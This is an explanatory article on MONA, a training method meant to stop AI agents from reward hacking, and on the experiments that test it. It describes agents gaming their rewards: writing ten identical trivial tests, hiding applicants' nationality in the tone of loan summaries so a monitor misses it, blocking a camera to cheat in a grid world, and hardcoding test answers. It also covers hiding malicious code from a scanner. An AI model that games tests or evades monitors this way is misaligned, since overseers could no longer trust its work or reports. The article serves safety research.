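**Programming.** The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It wrote ten tests, which another copy of the model scored for correctness. It then wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was given a problem about sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program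 sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers held back.

The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the program passes 60 per cent of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. The weighted totals are 0.69 for thorough tests and 1.08 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA scores the first step on the tests alone, which gives 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

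That result depends on the grader rating thorough tests at least slightly higher. In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests are also correct, so a grader that scored only correctness would rate them just as highly. Lindner replied that the model would then have no incentive to switch to trivial tests, but that the grader probably also rated thorough ones somewhat higher. The team had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. Lindner thinks their grader is a fair stand-in for a person, who would also find ten identical tests strange. This is plausible for such a clumsy hack, but less so for a set-up step that looks like good work.

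The researchers generated loan applications in which the "correct" decision was always to reject English applicants and approve Welsh ones. That decision matched the applicants' finances only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor but still scored above 0.4, because it had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

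In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. The penalty can't have caused the concealment in that run, and the researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before they trained it.

Camera Dropbox is a small grid world in which the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. An agent that pushes one box in front of the camera can push the other into the hole unseen and then push in the first, for nearly 2 points instead of 1. The approval came from the values of a policy that already did the task properly, sometimes with random noise added. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, and with long horizons it blocked the camera.

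Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent with a policy that always cheated, and MONA training stopped it from cheating. This shows that MONA changes what training rewards, as well as which behaviour the agent tries. But the overseer in this task knew the value of every correct move, which a real overseer would not.

### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA does not stop an agent from earning undeserved approval with a single action. A chatbot gets its reward immediately when it flatters a user, or when it recognises a vulnerable user and encourages a harmful habit. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty on long programs.

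They argue that this limit is worth accepting because an overseer can judge one step more easily than ten. Over many steps, an agent can interfere with later checks or reach situations that no person understands. But a single step is harder to judge when it is large. If a coding agent changes 5,000 lines in one step, a reviewer may miss a lot. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each step much smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm, and admit that this may severely constrain very capable agents.

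Scoring each step is not enough to prevent cheating if the agent can still plan across steps. The ordinary agents in all three tasks received step-by-step rewards and still cheated. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a related failure in language models trained on mathematics, where part of the reward was the share of correct steps in an answer. Some models split simple operations into many steps. If three of four steps are right, adding five trivial correct ones raises the share from 75 to 89 per cent. Under a different scoring rule, models put the whole solution into one step to get a perfect score. Both tricks work because the reward covers the whole answer, so they are not evidence against MONA.

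Richard Ngo raised a harder objection in 2020, arguing that a judge who imagines the future can also be fooled about it. In an example Filan takes from him, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The judge imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well and approves, without realising that it would be propaganda for AI. The agent then gets approval for starting a harmful long-term plan, even though it looks only one step ahead. MONA narrows the problem, because real sales would not add to the reward for the first paragraph. But the agent can still exploit errors in the judge's forecast, and the approval model may add its own errors.

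### Approval that depends on outcomes

Improving the judge's forecast by showing what an action leads to can bring the hack back. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting it make the decision, and using the result as approval for the summary. Each update still covered only one step, but the approval now included the reward from the next step. The agent again wrote nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model reacted to that tone and made the decisions that earned rewards.

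The researchers describe a range of ways to produce approval, from safest to least safe:

- The overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves.
- The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching it do so.
- The overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market.
- The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result.
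- The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
- The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary training.

With a prediction market, a hack can return without anyone intending it. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the summary's price. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why traders valued it so highly. More accurate forecasts of reward can therefore make approval less safe if the reward is flawed.

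### What short-sightedness costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it proved to be brilliant. An overseer who agreed with them would have discouraged it. In Go, that would only make the agent play worse, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward has flaws, a move that baffles the overseer may be either brilliant or a hack, and MONA keeps the agent from learning either kind.

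Short-sighted agents also depend on good judgements in every situation, as Knox and Stone's test with a blocked route showed. In Camera Dropbox, noisy approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task. Letting it plan a few steps ahead helped, and even with a lot of noise there was a planning horizon at which it did well without cheating. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. A designer who doesn't know what hacks exist can't work out how many steps they take, and so has to guess cautiously.

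For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually detect and correct. They thought it more useful where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They compared ordinary training against a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. An agent that loses reward whenever a scanner catches its malicious code may learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would be rewarded for compressing the code only if the overseer saw that as a useful step.

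### Replacing exact approval with a learned model

The Camera Dropbox experiments used approval calculated from the correct behaviour. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this calculation with two simple classifiers. One predicted the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it belonged to the hack. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second.

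| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team had released, and only the last comes from a new training run. The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it failed at the task about 88 per cent of the time. An agent that can rarely push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence of blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent.

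The short training runs make this explanation more likely. Heath's runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, and the best one lasted 1,536, while the original experiments ran for about a million. Most settings had only one run, so luck could account for some of the differences. All the results come from one author and one grid of 16 cells.

The classifiers also needed labelled examples of the hack. An overseer who can supply those could penalise the hack directly, whereas MONA is mainly meant to prevent hacks that nobody has recognised. A stronger test would train the approval model only on people's judgements of single moves, then continue training the agent until it either mastered the task or started to block the camera.
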